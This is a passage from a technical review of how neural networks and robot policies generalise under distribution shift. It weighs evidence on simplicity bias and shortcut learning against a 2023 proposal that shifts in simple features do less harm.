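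On the real robot, more varied training data sometimes lowered the success rate. Xie and colleagues trained one policy on only the 35% of demonstrations that came from the same setting as the tests, and another on an equally large sample of all the demonstrations. The two policies did about equally well under most changes, but with new distracting objects, the one trained on more varied data succeeded 44.4% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the other.

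If a lack of variety in the training data were the main problem, training on more varied scenes should fix it. Fei and colleagues gave one model more than 20,000 additional demonstrations in varied scenes. Its success rate after a camera change rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its success rate after a change in starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. How strongly the smaller gain counts against this explanation depends on how widely the starting position varied in the new demonstrations.

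*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers gave the model π0.5 ten extra demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, covering five kinds of change, and then tested it on other tasks. Its success rate rose from 78.7% to 91.7% with a changed robot state, from 8.1% to only 20.8% with a changed camera, and from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the robot's path. The small number of demonstrations may explain the camera result, since coping with new viewpoints could take more examples than avoiding an obstacle. If so, viewpoint is the more complex feature in roughly the sense of the 2023 proposal.

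The two benchmarks also appear to mean different things by a changed camera. Both tested four versions of the model OpenVLA-OFT, with these success rates after a camera change, in percent:

| Version of OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | *LIBERO-Pro2.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Outside and wrist cameras | 56.4 | 15.4 |
| Outside camera only | 10.4 | 65.0 |
| Both cameras, trained jointly on all four groups of tasks | 55.6 | 13.8 |
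| Same, plus the varied demonstrations | 92.8 | 9.6 |

Removing the wrist camera severely hurts the model in Fei and colleagues' benchmark but helps it greatly in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. Fei and colleagues moved only the outside camera, while in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* the affected camera depends on the task. The most likely explanation is that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* often moved the wrist camera, which doesn't affect a model that doesn't use it. If so, the varied demonstrations taught the model to cope with a moving outside camera but not a moving wrist camera. The two cameras' viewpoints are therefore separate features, and varying one in training doesn't protect against a shift in the other.

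### Changes that call for a different movement

A second rival explanation is that robustness depends on how a factor is linked to the correct action. Wang and colleagues suggest in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* that models are largely robust to changes in appearance, such as lighting. But a new camera or robot position changes how the image relates to the geometry that determines the movement.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* allows a fairly direct test of this idea. When the researchers changed the colour or surface of an object or its container, the 17 policies still succeeded in 86% of trials on average. Success fell to 39% when they moved or turned the object to be picked up, which, unlike a change of colour or surface, changes the movement required. Fei and colleagues similarly found that adding irrelevant objects barely affected several models, but moving the target object sharply lowered their success.

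Many policies seem to repeat movements they have memorised. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, some reached for an object's usual place after the researchers had moved it, and made grasping movements even when the researchers had removed it. A policy that receives several recent images can also learn the shortcut of continuing its current movement. If a demonstration changes direction at only 3 of 60 steps, a policy that always continues the last movement chooses correctly at 95% of steps but fails the task every time. Low error on recorded demonstrations is therefore a poor predictor of success, even when conditions haven't changed.

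A more basic problem is that moving a camera may not be a covariate shift. If a camera turns by 5°, an object one metre away appears where an object about 9 cm to the side would have appeared before, so the same position in the image now requires a different movement. The relation between input and correct action stays fixed only if something else in the input shows that the camera has turned. Otherwise the relation has changed, and the 2023 proposal doesn't apply.

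In *RoboCasa-Shift*, turning the camera by up to 10° lowered the GR00T policy's success by only 14 points. Without correction, a full 10° turn would put the policy's reach off by about 18 cm at a distance of one metre, enough to miss most kitchen objects. The policy therefore apparently had information that let it correct for the turn. It may have recognised the new angle from the surroundings or relied on the wrist camera, which the experimenters left unchanged.

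Geometry doesn't explain every result. Blurring an image moves nothing in it, but the same policy completed no tasks under strong blur. Putting new paper on the real robot's counter didn't change the correct movement either, but performance fell by 39 points. In both cases the policy may have had trouble locating the object. A broader explanation is that a shift does harm when it disrupts the information a policy uses to choose its movements. This fits most of the results, but it is hard to apply in advance because someone must first find out which information the policy uses.

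### When two factors change together

Outside a benchmark, a robot that moves to a new kitchen encounters new lighting, textures and camera angles at once, so a ranking of single factors is more useful if their effects combine predictably.

Xie and colleagues found that two changes together usually do little more harm than the more harmful one alone. For 16 of 21 pairs in simulation, the success rate with both changes was within 6% of the rate with the more harmful change alone. On the real robot, the success rate was 52.8% with a new table texture and 55.6% when the background was also new. Fei and colleagues found that combining changes did more harm. In 2,000 trials of each pair with OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate was consistently lower than it would be if the two effects were independent. For example, if one change leaves 80% of the original success rate and another leaves 50%, both together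 would leave 40% if their effects were independent, and about 50% if they combined as in Xie and colleagues' study.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one combination of changes reduced success far more than either change alone. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of trials after a change in how an object fits its container, and in 87% to 99% after a change in appearance. With both changes, all five succeeded in only 9% to 13%. The tests used eight tasks, so a policy that always solved one and never solved the others would score 12.5%. The drop may be less alarming than it looks, because policies with very different strengths all scored near this figure, which suggests that the combined changes made most of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy.

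### Adding a measure of simplicity

The rankings of factors test the proxy only if someone also measures how simple each factor is. In the simulation by Xie and colleagues, lighting has two adjustable numbers, the table's position has three and the camera's pose has seven. If these counts are taken as a rough guess at simplicity, the results mildly favour the 2023 proposal, because new lighting did less harm than new table positions or camera poses. But the counts can't explain why the same textures did more harm on a table than in the background.

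Whether other factors count as simple or complex depends on the auxiliary task. Some policies receive the robot's joint angles as input, so identifying the starting position would be trivial, and starting position would count as a very simple feature. Predicting how the arm will move from that position is harder, so with that task it could count as complex. The results for starting position would be strong evidence against the proposal under the first task but might support it under the second.

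The same simulation would suit a proper test, because every factor varies in its training data. Xie and colleagues drew the training and test values for camera and table position from the same ranges, so their results for these factors are closer to in-distribution generalisation than to generalisation under a shift. The drop in success roughly doubled when they widened both the training and test ranges from 2.5 cm to 7.5 cm on either side. They did not report results for training on the narrow range and testing on the wide one.

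An experimenter could first train auxiliary networks to predict each factor from images, and score them by the share of variation they explain, so that scores for factors measured in centimetres are comparable with scores for brightness. The experimenter could then shift each factor beyond its training range by the same fraction of that range. Textures and distracting objects have no numerical range, so whole categories of these would have to be held out instead. The seven factors form 21 pairs, and guessing would identify the safer factor in about half of them. To be useful, the proxy would have to do clearly better than guessing, and also beat the simpler rule that a shift is safe if it leaves the correct movement unchanged.

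## Tests that break the link between a simple feature and the label

Simchowitz and colleagues mostly changed how often a feature's values occur. Many other studies take a simple feature that predicts the label in training and break that link at test time. Networks then often fail badly, even when another feature in the same input would have given the right answer. The feature that stops predicting the label is called a shortcut, and a feature whose link to the label holds everywhere is called a core feature. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to fit the data with simple functions or simple features first. These failures appear to contradict the 2023 proposal.

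### A digit joined to a vehicle

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah, Tamuly and colleagues trained networks on images with two halves. Images in the first class had a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car, and images in the second had a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck. There were 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The digits alone are enough to classify every image correctly, and a network that saw only the vehicles was right 95.4% of the time.

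Replacing one half of each test image with the same half of another image, chosen at random, measures how much a network relies on that half. In four standard image networks, replacing the vehicle half had no effect on accuracy, while replacing the digit half reduced accuracy to chance.

Both tests place a random digit above a random vehicle, with each digit and vehicle as common as before, so their inputs have the same distribution. The tests differ only in which half of the image determines the correct label. Shuffling the digits lowered accuracy because the vehicle determined the label in that test. Someone who wanted a digit classifier would have found the same networks perfectly robust.

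In another of their experiments, networks relied on a simple input even though more complex ones predicted the label better, so indifference between two equally good clues can't explain the result. Each example had 50 numerical inputs. A single threshold on the first gave the right label in 95% of cases. Each of the other 49 gave the right label every time, but only with six thresholds, because the classes alternated along it in seven bands. Networks reached 100% accuracy on new data when given only the banded inputs, but 94% to 95% when given all 50. With all 50, shuffling the banded inputs barely changed accuracy, while shuffling the simple one lowered it to about 50%. Searching over learning rates and other training settings didn't help.

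The simple input lowered these networks' accuracy on fresh in-distribution data by about five points, so simplicity bias can do harm without any shift. The example also depends on how simplicity is measured. Shah and colleagues count an input as simpler if separating the classes takes fewer cuts. If simplicity were instead measured with an auxiliary task that predicts the label from one kind of input at a time, the banded inputs would be simpler, since networks make no errors with them. The harmful shift would then be in the complex input, as the 2023 proposal predicts.

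Later work supports the basic finding. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks trained on images of textures relied on a few low-frequency components, which describe gradual changes across an image, although the many high-frequency components predicted the label better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* applied a modified form of gradient descent to the joined images in successive rounds. Networks from later rounds held more information about the vehicle in their middle layers, so a lack of information in the images does not explain why standard training ignores the vehicle.

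### Why networks use a feature they don't need

A network may use the shortcut even when the core feature is just as simple and always right. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2021) show this in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and identify two reasons.

The first concerns the size of the weights. Among classifiers that fit all the training data, gradient descent tends towards the one that separates the classes with the smallest weights. On handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights have to grow with the number of examples, probably because a larger sample contains more unusual cases. In Waterbirds, a classifier that uses only the bird has to fit all 4,795 training images from the bird alone. If it also uses the background, it can get most of them right with one extra weight, and then needs the bird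 mainly for the 240 images where the background is unusual for that type of bird. The classifier that uses both can therefore have smaller weights overall.

The other reason is that gradient descent takes a long time to undo its first steps. Suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, each +1 or −1. The core input always equals the label, and the shortcut equals it 95% of the time. At the start, every example pushes on the weights with equal strength. The average push is 1 on the core weight and 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 on the shortcut weight, so the classifier learns the shortcut almost as fast as the core feature. As the classifier fits the examples where the shortcut matches the label, they push less, and the examples where it doesn't match stop the shortcut weight from growing further.

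This example has an exact solution if the loss is exponential and the training steps are very small. For an agreement rate p and training time t, the weights are

w_core = ½·[ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

w_shortcut = ½·[ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

The shortcut weight approaches ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.47 for p = 0.95, and never returns to zero. The core weight keeps growing slowly, so the shortcut weight falls from 37% of the core weight at t = 100 to 18% at t = 10,000 and 11% at t = 1,000,000. The classifier gets all four combinations right throughout, but at t = 100 a misleading shortcut value 2.7 times as large as in training would be enough to reverse its answer. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of such tasks, the ratio of the shortcut weight to the core weight falls in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

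They also isolated this second effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. Next, they duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as large. The duplicates added no new images to fit, so the first reason doesn't apply, but networks trained on the larger set were still less robust to changes in the shortcut.

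A feature can lower accuracy even when it has no obvious link to the label. In another of their experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs with a coloured tint. Most were bluish and a few greenish, in the same proportions for both animals. When every test image was greenish, accuracy fell by 20 points. The researchers attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and differences between the colour channels. An overall tint is about as simple as a feature can be, and only its frequency changed, so the result is some evidence against the 2023 proposal. The test is incomplete because they didn't shift a more complex feature for comparison.

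### Which feature the network learns first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the shortcut to dominate early training. Let b_c and b_s be the strengths of the core feature and the shortcut, meaning how strongly the network's output responds to each as training begins. Let α be the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. They analyse a very wide network that processes the two features in separate parts and adds the results. Its core part starts to learn at the rate b_c/2 and its shortcut part at the rate b_s(2α − 1)/2. The network therefore learns the shortcut faster if

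b_s(2α − 1) > b_c

The margin is the network's output in favour of the correct label, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. On ordinary examples the two parts work together, and on exceptions they work against each other. If the shortcut is twice as strong as the core feature (b_c = 1, b_s = 2), the initial rates are:

| Agreement α | Core part | Shortcut part | Margin on ordinary examples | Margin on exceptions |
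|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.9 | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

With 95% agreement, the network at first gets worse at the exceptions. The condition applies only to the start of training, and solving the same equations numerically shows that the network later recovers. The margin on exceptions falls until about t = 4 and becomes positive at about t = 15, long after the network starts classifying the ordinary examples correctly. If training stopped at t = 10, the network would get every exception wrong, even though the data contain enough information to get them right.

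Strength in this sense differs from simplicity as Simchowitz and colleagues define it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn whatever accounts for the most variation in the raw pixels, such as the colour of a digit. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) uses images of digits that contain a single misleading pixel. Networks do better with the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on small random batches, when the pixel is faint, but better with the newer method Muon, which learns both features at the same time, when it is bright. A network could presumably detect the pixel almost perfectly at either brightness, so an auxiliary task would give it the same simplicity in both cases.

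### A shortcut that delays a harder rule

In Fazla and Hashemi's analysis, the network can respond to both features from the start. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a core feature that the network has to construct. Each example has d inputs, all +1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two inputs, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal, so neither input predicts it alone. The third input is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

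SGD on a network with one hidden layer provably learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The network's response to the XOR rule grows from a starting value smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the shortcut gives confident correct answers on the ordinary examples, those examples hardly change the weights, which also slows the learning of XOR. If exceptions are rare enough (λ has to shrink faster than 1/log d), the trained network classifies nearly all ordinary examples correctly and misclassifies nearly all exceptions. This happens even with about as much data as SGD would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

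The outlook is better if exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share, some neurons learned XOR after a few hundred steps, while others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for a simplified network with a single neuron, which estimates when XOR overtakes the shortcut:

time = ln(√γ / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ), with γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

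where w₀ is the initial weight on XOR. With w₀ = 0.001, the time is about 16 if 20% of examples are exceptions, 50 if 2% are, and 315 if 0.2% are. The network can therefore recover, but recovery takes much longer when exceptions are rare.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

These results depend on how well each feature predicts the label as well as on how hard it is to learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine the two in one measure. They treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a model for N examples is

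model cost + N × data cost per example

The data cost is the average number of bits needed to state the correct label once the model has made its prediction. A model that is always right and fully confident has a data cost of zero, and one that gives each of two labels a probability of one half has a data cost of one bit.

The model cost is the area between an in-distribution learning curve and the curve's final level. The curve shows how the loss on fresh examples falls as the training set grows. If the loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit to 0 over the first 4,000 examples, the area is 2,000 bits. A feature that a network can learn from a few examples has a small model cost. To measure one feature at a time, Marty and colleagues shuffle all the others so that only that feature can help predict the label.

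The auxiliary tasks in the 2023 paper use a single training-set size, while this area covers the whole curve. The data cost also reflects how well the feature predicts the label in the main task, which the auxiliary tasks don't measure.

Suppose colour takes 20 bits to learn and gives the right label 75% of the time, while the shape of a digit takes 2,000 bits and is always right. Encoding the labels using colour then takes another 0.81 bits per example. With 1,000 examples, colour needs about 830 bits in total and shape needs 2,000. Shape starts to need fewer bits than colour at about 2,400 examples. A more reliable shortcut takes more data to displace. If colour were right 95% of the time, encoding the labels would take only 0.29 bits per example, and the switch to shape would come at about 6,900 examples.

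The same reasoning predicts that more data can make a network less robust when the shortcut is the complex feature. Suppose the digit's shape gives the right label only 85% of the time, so encoding each label given the digit takes 0.61 bits on average. Suppose also that a shortcut is always right in training but takes 20,000 bits to describe. The network should then rely on the digit up to about 30,000 training examples and on the shortcut after that.

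### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested both predictions with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to classify whether a digit was at least 5. In the first experiment, the label was always correct and the digit's colour matched it in 75% of images. The network relied mostly on colour when the training set was small, and switched to the digit itself when the training set was larger.

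In the second experiment, the experimenters reversed 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Half the images came from an environment where green went with one label and red with the other. The colours were swapped in the environment that supplied the other half, so colour alone could not predict the label. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 random patterns, 50 for each environment. A network that memorised the patterns could identify the environment and then use the colour to predict the label.

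With moderate amounts of data, the network relied on the digit. With more data, it learned the patterns and relied less on the digit, so it became more vulnerable to images from an unfamiliar environment. Simplicity bias protected the network until it had enough data to learn the patterns, because the digit was both the reliable feature and the simpler one. After that, the network was vulnerable to a shift in the complex feature, as the 2023 proposal would predict. The theorem doesn't cover this example, though, because an additive predictor can't represent a rule in which the watermark reverses the meaning of the colour.

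The researchers repeated the experiments with different levels of noise and different numbers of patterns, each time comparing the training-set size at which the bit counts predicted a switch with the size at which shuffling showed that reliance had changed. The two sizes had a correlation of 0.976. This is strong evidence that simplicity and predictiveness together determine which feature a network uses, at least for a small network and a few well-separated features. The calculation assumes that a model uses one feature or another, but the trained networks moved gradually between them. It also takes a lot of computation, because each point on a learning curve requires training a new network.

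### Larger models

Whether a stronger preference for simplicity helps a large model seems to depend on the task. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. In some models they replaced the function that each unit applies to its input with a smoother one. This reduced sensitivity to fine detail much more than sensitivity to gradual changes, which they treat as a stronger simplicity bias. They then trained the models further on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One of them, a ResNet-50, had these accuracies, in percent:

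| Test | Original | Stronger simplicity bias |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 90.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected images) | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Images altered by an attack to fool the model | 41.2 | 26.6 |

The stronger bias slightly improved performance on new photographs but seriously reduced it under attack. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the ResNet models did best with a milder increase in the bias, while a model with a different architecture did best on average with a slight decrease. Chang and colleagues suggest that recognising animals in detailed scenes requires more fine detail.

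None of these tests breaks a known link between a feature and the label, so they leave open whether the stronger bias increased reliance on shortcuts. But they show that a model with a simplicity bias won't necessarily generalise badly.

### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The 2023 theorem covers changes in correlation as well as in frequency. Simchowitz and colleagues write that, in the most favourable case, correlations between the two features "play no role in the generalization performance". In the shortcut experiments, therefore, either at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail or its bound must be too weak to matter, and which of these is true varies between experiments.

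In the experiment with joined digits and vehicles, the training data contain no exceptions to the pairing, such as a zero above a truck. The density ratio for such an image is therefore infinite, and the data don't determine its correct label. Defenders of the 2023 proposal can fairly say that this experiment doesn't count against it. The best reply is the experiment with 50 inputs, where the networks preferred the less accurate feature even though the training data showed that the others were more accurate.

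Having some exceptions may not be enough to rule out reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the two labels are coded as 0 and 1, and an additive model relies completely on a shortcut that it should ignore, so that changing the shortcut moves its prediction by 1. If a share λ of each class are exceptions, the error in f is λ(1 − λ), which is 0.0475 when 5% are exceptions and just under 0.001 when 0.1% are. A guarantee that the error in f is below 0.001 would rule out complete reliance in the first case but not in the second. With n training examples, the theorem bounds this error by roughly C/n in favourable cases, where C depends on the complexity of the functions and the noise. The guarantee is therefore useful only if λn, the number of exceptions, is well above C.

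Waterbirds has 240 exceptions, which would probably be plenty for an additive model with clean inputs. But learning to recognise the bird in a photograph is so hard that C may be very large, and 240 may be few by comparison.

Other failures arise because gradient descent may stop short of the exact minimum that the theorem assumes. In the XOR task, the target is additive if x is the shortcut and y is the first two inputs together. An additive model that received only these three inputs and fitted the data exactly would have to ignore the shortcut once the data included both shortcut values with the same values of the other two inputs. SGD can take far longer to ignore it. Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment with duplicated images also suggests that failures can come from incomplete optimisation, since the duplicates added no information and only changed how strongly each group affected training.

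Even finding an exact minimum may not help if there are several. A large network can fit the ordinary examples with the shortcut and memorise the exceptions one by one. In the experiment with 50 inputs, the networks fitted more than 98% of the training data but only about 95% of fresh data, which suggests they did this. The 2023 theorem avoids the problem by limiting how complex the functions can be, but such limits may be too loose to guarantee anything for large networks.

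When the core feature is noisy, using the shortcut can be the right decision on the training distribution. Suppose a digit's shape indicates the right label 85% of the time and its colour 90% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, colour is right 61% of the time, so the best classifier follows colour. If colour then becomes unrelated to the label, shape is right in 85% of disagreements. This changes the relation between the inputs and the expected label, so it is not a covariate shift, and neither the theorem nor the broader 2023 proposal covers it.

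Photographs can produce a similar effect without any wrong labels. A person may be able to identify every bird, but a network that recognises only some of them still gains information from the background. For that network, the bird is a noisy feature even though the whole picture determines the label, so the model is not well specified in the theorem's sense. The simplest remedy is to make the network better at recognising birds, which might reduce its reliance on the background even if the number of exceptions stays the same. However, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can rely on shortcuts even when they receive the two features as separate inputs and don't have to extract them from pixels.

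Defenders of the 2023 proposal can also point out that it compares two shifts. A network may rely too much on the background and still lose more accuracy when the birds change than when the background does. The shortcut experiments usually measure only the harm from breaking one link, so they are a poor test of that comparison. They also tend to use strong correlations, and their results show that networks can learn the core feature given enough data and enough exceptions to the correlation.

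Critics can reply that strong correlations with few exceptions are common in practice, and that the original claim didn't exclude them. This seems right to me, so the claim that networks are consistently more resilient to shifts in simple features is too broad if it includes a simple feature's link to the label. Most of this evidence is consistent with a narrower claim about frequencies, limited to features that matter to the task and vary fairly independently in training. The tinted cats and dogs give some reason to doubt even this claim, because accuracy fell by 20 points although the experimenters had made the tint independent of the label.

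## How well in-distribution measurements predict behaviour under shift

Even the narrower claim about frequencies is useful in practice only if ordinary measurements, made before any shift, identify the safer feature. Simchowitz and colleagues tested this on seven pairs of features: two in the synthetic regression, two in the face images, and one each in the bird images, the satellite images and the robot simulation. In all seven, the feature that looked simpler on the auxiliary tasks was the safer one to shift. If the auxiliary tasks had no predictive value, so that each result was a coin flip, this would happen one time in 128.

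That figure overstates the evidence, because the experimenters chose the pairs. They built the regression so that one function was more complex, and they picked facial attributes with very different generalisation errors. Some of the pairs also share data. Both regression settings use the same kind of simple function, and one network supplied the auxiliary results for both pairs of facial attributes. Counting each dataset once leaves five agreements, which coin flips would produce one time in 32. Even seven independent agreements would be weak evidence that the proxy is reliable, since a proxy that was right only 65% of the time would get seven in a row about one time in twenty.

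The cruder assumption that shifting the label does more harm would also have done well. It would have given the same predictions for four of the seven pairs (the birds, the satellite images and both pairs of facial attributes) without training any auxiliary networks, because the complex feature in those pairs was the label or nearly determined it.

All seven pairs agree with the proposal, but the paper's discussion says only that simplicity was predictive "in most of our experiments". Either this wording is cautious or it refers to exceptions that the paper doesn't describe. Such exceptions would weaken the evidence. If seven out of ten pairs had agreed, for example, coin flips would do at least as well 17% of the time.

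Each pair also gives only a ranking, and seven rankings can't show whether a larger difference in simplicity means a larger difference in harm. The owner of a walking robot couldn't use them to predict whether new terrain will lower its performance by 5 percentage points or 50. A limited search found no published replication, although one could be part of a paper on another subject.

### Three kinds of error

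The theorem concerns the error in recovering a function from noisy data. The experiments measure something else: the generalisation gap in the regression, and mostly the error on fresh data elsewhere. Linear regression shows how these are related. With d parameters, n examples and noise of variance σ², the average squared errors are roughly

- σ²(1 − d/n) on the training data,
- σ²(1 + d/n) on fresh data,
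- σ²·d/n in recovering the function.

The gap is therefore twice the error in recovering the function, and the noise that no model could predict cancels out. This makes the gap a good measure of that error if the model can represent the true function. Otherwise, the part the model fails to capture raises both the training and test errors, so it doesn't show up in the gap.

Here are three imaginary functions, each learned from 10,000 examples:

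| | Error on fresh data | Gap | Error in recovering the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels (σ² = 0.1), 100 parameters | 0.101 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Cleaner labels (σ² = 0.01), 2,000 parameters | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| No noise, 100 parameters, but the model can't capture 0.05 of the variance | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.051 |

The three functions rank differently in each column. The theorem excludes the last row because the theorem assumes that the model can represent the true function. For a network that processes photographs, nobody can check this assumption directly.

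Brown hair in CelebA looks like such a case. Its gap of 0.1 points is the smallest of all 40 attributes, compared with 0.3 points for baldness. But the network misclassifies brown hair in 11.5% of test images and baldness in only 1.2%, and 26 attributes have a lower test error than brown hair. The network may be too limited to learn the attribute, or people may disagree about which hair is brown and which is black.

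Gap and test error rank the 40 attributes in similar orders. Their rank correlation, calculated from the accuracies in the 2023 paper, is about 0.84 (1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation). They differ on which attribute is simpler in 117 of the 780 possible pairs (15%), and 26 of those pairs include brown hair.

The gap is also hard to measure precisely, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Both accuracies for brown hair have a standard error of 0.9 points over four replicates. If those errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is thirteen times the gap itself. For about half of the attributes, the gap is less than twice its standard error, so four replicates are too few to rank the simpler half. The test error is easier to measure but includes any noise in the labels.

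The auxiliary tasks also differ in what the network predicts. In the regression, it predicts f₀(x), the simple feature's contribution to the target, whereas with photographs it predicts the feature itself, such as the background. Suppose a target switched between yes and no six times as an object's hue went from red to violet. A network could easily learn to name the hue, so hue would count as simple under this kind of auxiliary task. But the function that connects hue to the target is complicated, and the theorem is about that function.

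### How easily a network can extract a feature

Researchers have tested a related proxy more thoroughly in language models. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned pre-trained models on a small task and tried to predict when a model would use a shortcut instead of the feature that defines the label. They measured each feature's extractability, which is higher when a network needs fewer bits to learn to detect the feature. This is the description length used in the experiments with coloured digits.

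The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In some versions, a sentence was grammatical if its verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was a surface property such as the sentence's length or its opening word. At first, the shortcut appeared in every grammatical training sentence and in no ungrammatical one. The experimenters then added ungrammatical sentences that had the shortcut, and recorded the smallest share of these counterexamples at which the model became almost perfect at the task.

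They repeated this for 20 pairs of features. The easier the core feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2.

The effect can be large, as in a synthetic version where each example was a sequence of ten numbers and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, a small network learned to ignore the shortcut even though counterexamples made up only 0.1% of the data. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, learning it took about a thousand times as many bits as learning the shortcut, and the network kept relying on the shortcut even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

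This is a better test of a proxy than the one in the 2023 paper, because it covers more pairs and measures the outcome on a scale. However, the 20 pairs come from only three grammatical constructions, so they are not fully independent. Lovering and colleagues saw similar trends when they replaced description length with the loss on held-out data, which is close to what the 2023 auxiliary tasks measure. In-distribution measurements can therefore help predict how a model will behave under shift.

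This prediction is the opposite of the 2023 proposal's, in which a feature that is easy to learn is safe to shift. Here, an easy shortcut is the one a model is most likely to rely on, so breaking its link to the label does the most harm. The two predictions can both be true, because the 2023 proposal concerns changes in how often a feature occurs, and this one concerns changes in its correlation with the label. But someone who only knows that backgrounds are easy to learn can't tell whether a shift in them will do much harm without also knowing which kind of shift to expect.

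*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards. Neither result proves that models rely on a feature because it is easy to extract. Proving that would require making a feature easier to extract and checking whether models then rely on it more.

The timing of extractability measurements also matters. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before training on the main task. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that shortcuts became easier to extract after training with methods meant to reduce models' reliance on them. Measuring at that stage could therefore suggest that a model relies on shortcuts more when it relies on them less. Probes, the small networks that researchers train to detect features, can also memorise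 their training data. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) notes that the usual way of using probes can lead to paradoxical results.

### Ranking models and ranking features

There is much more evidence on a question that sounds similar: whether the model with the best in-distribution accuracy also does best under a shift. It compares many models under one shift, while the 2023 proposal compares shifts in different features for one model. Success at one doesn't imply success at the other, as four imaginary models show:

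| Accuracy (%) | No shift | Simple feature shifts | Complex feature shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Model C | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| Model D | 90 | 75 | 60 |

Of models A and B, the one with higher in-distribution accuracy does better under both shifts. Contrary to the 2023 proposal, though, shifting the simple feature harms both models more than shifting the complex one. The results for C and D are consistent with the proposal, since shifting the simple feature harms both models less, but the model with higher in-distribution accuracy does worse under both shifts.

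*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) provides the best-known evidence on ranking models. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy under a shift, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. On a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, in-distribution accuracy explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy among 1,060 models. On the later satellite images, it explained 98.4% among 162 models. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line, but rarely off it.

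On some datasets, in-distribution accuracy predicted accuracy under shift less well. Models that detected tumours in tissue samples with 95% accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. In-distribution accuracy explained 88% of the variation in pretrained models' accuracy on wildlife photographs from new cameras, but only 54% for models trained from scratch.

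*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives one theoretical reason to expect a linear relation between in-distribution error and error under shift. It analyses a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so only the output layer learns. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is linear, and only the input distribution shifts. As the number of input dimensions, hidden units and training examples grow in proportion, the error under shift becomes an exact linear function of the in-distribution error across networks with different numbers of hidden units. This result requires more hidden units than training examples and no penalty on large weights. The relation clearly fails when there are too few hidden units.

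Their paper also ranks some shifts by how harmful they are, based on whether the test inputs vary in the same directions as the training inputs did, not on how hard each feature is to learn. To see why this matters in ordinary linear regression, suppose two independent features each affect the target through a single coefficient, so they are equally simple in the theorem's sense, but the first has a variance of 1 in training and the second a variance of 0.01. The average squared error in a coefficient is inversely proportional to the feature's variance in training, so adding the same amount of variance at test time does 100 times as much harm for the second feature. Multiplying both variances by the same factor would do equal harm. A proxy based on simplicity alone wouldn't capture this difference, unless the experimenter sized the shifts relative to the variation in training.

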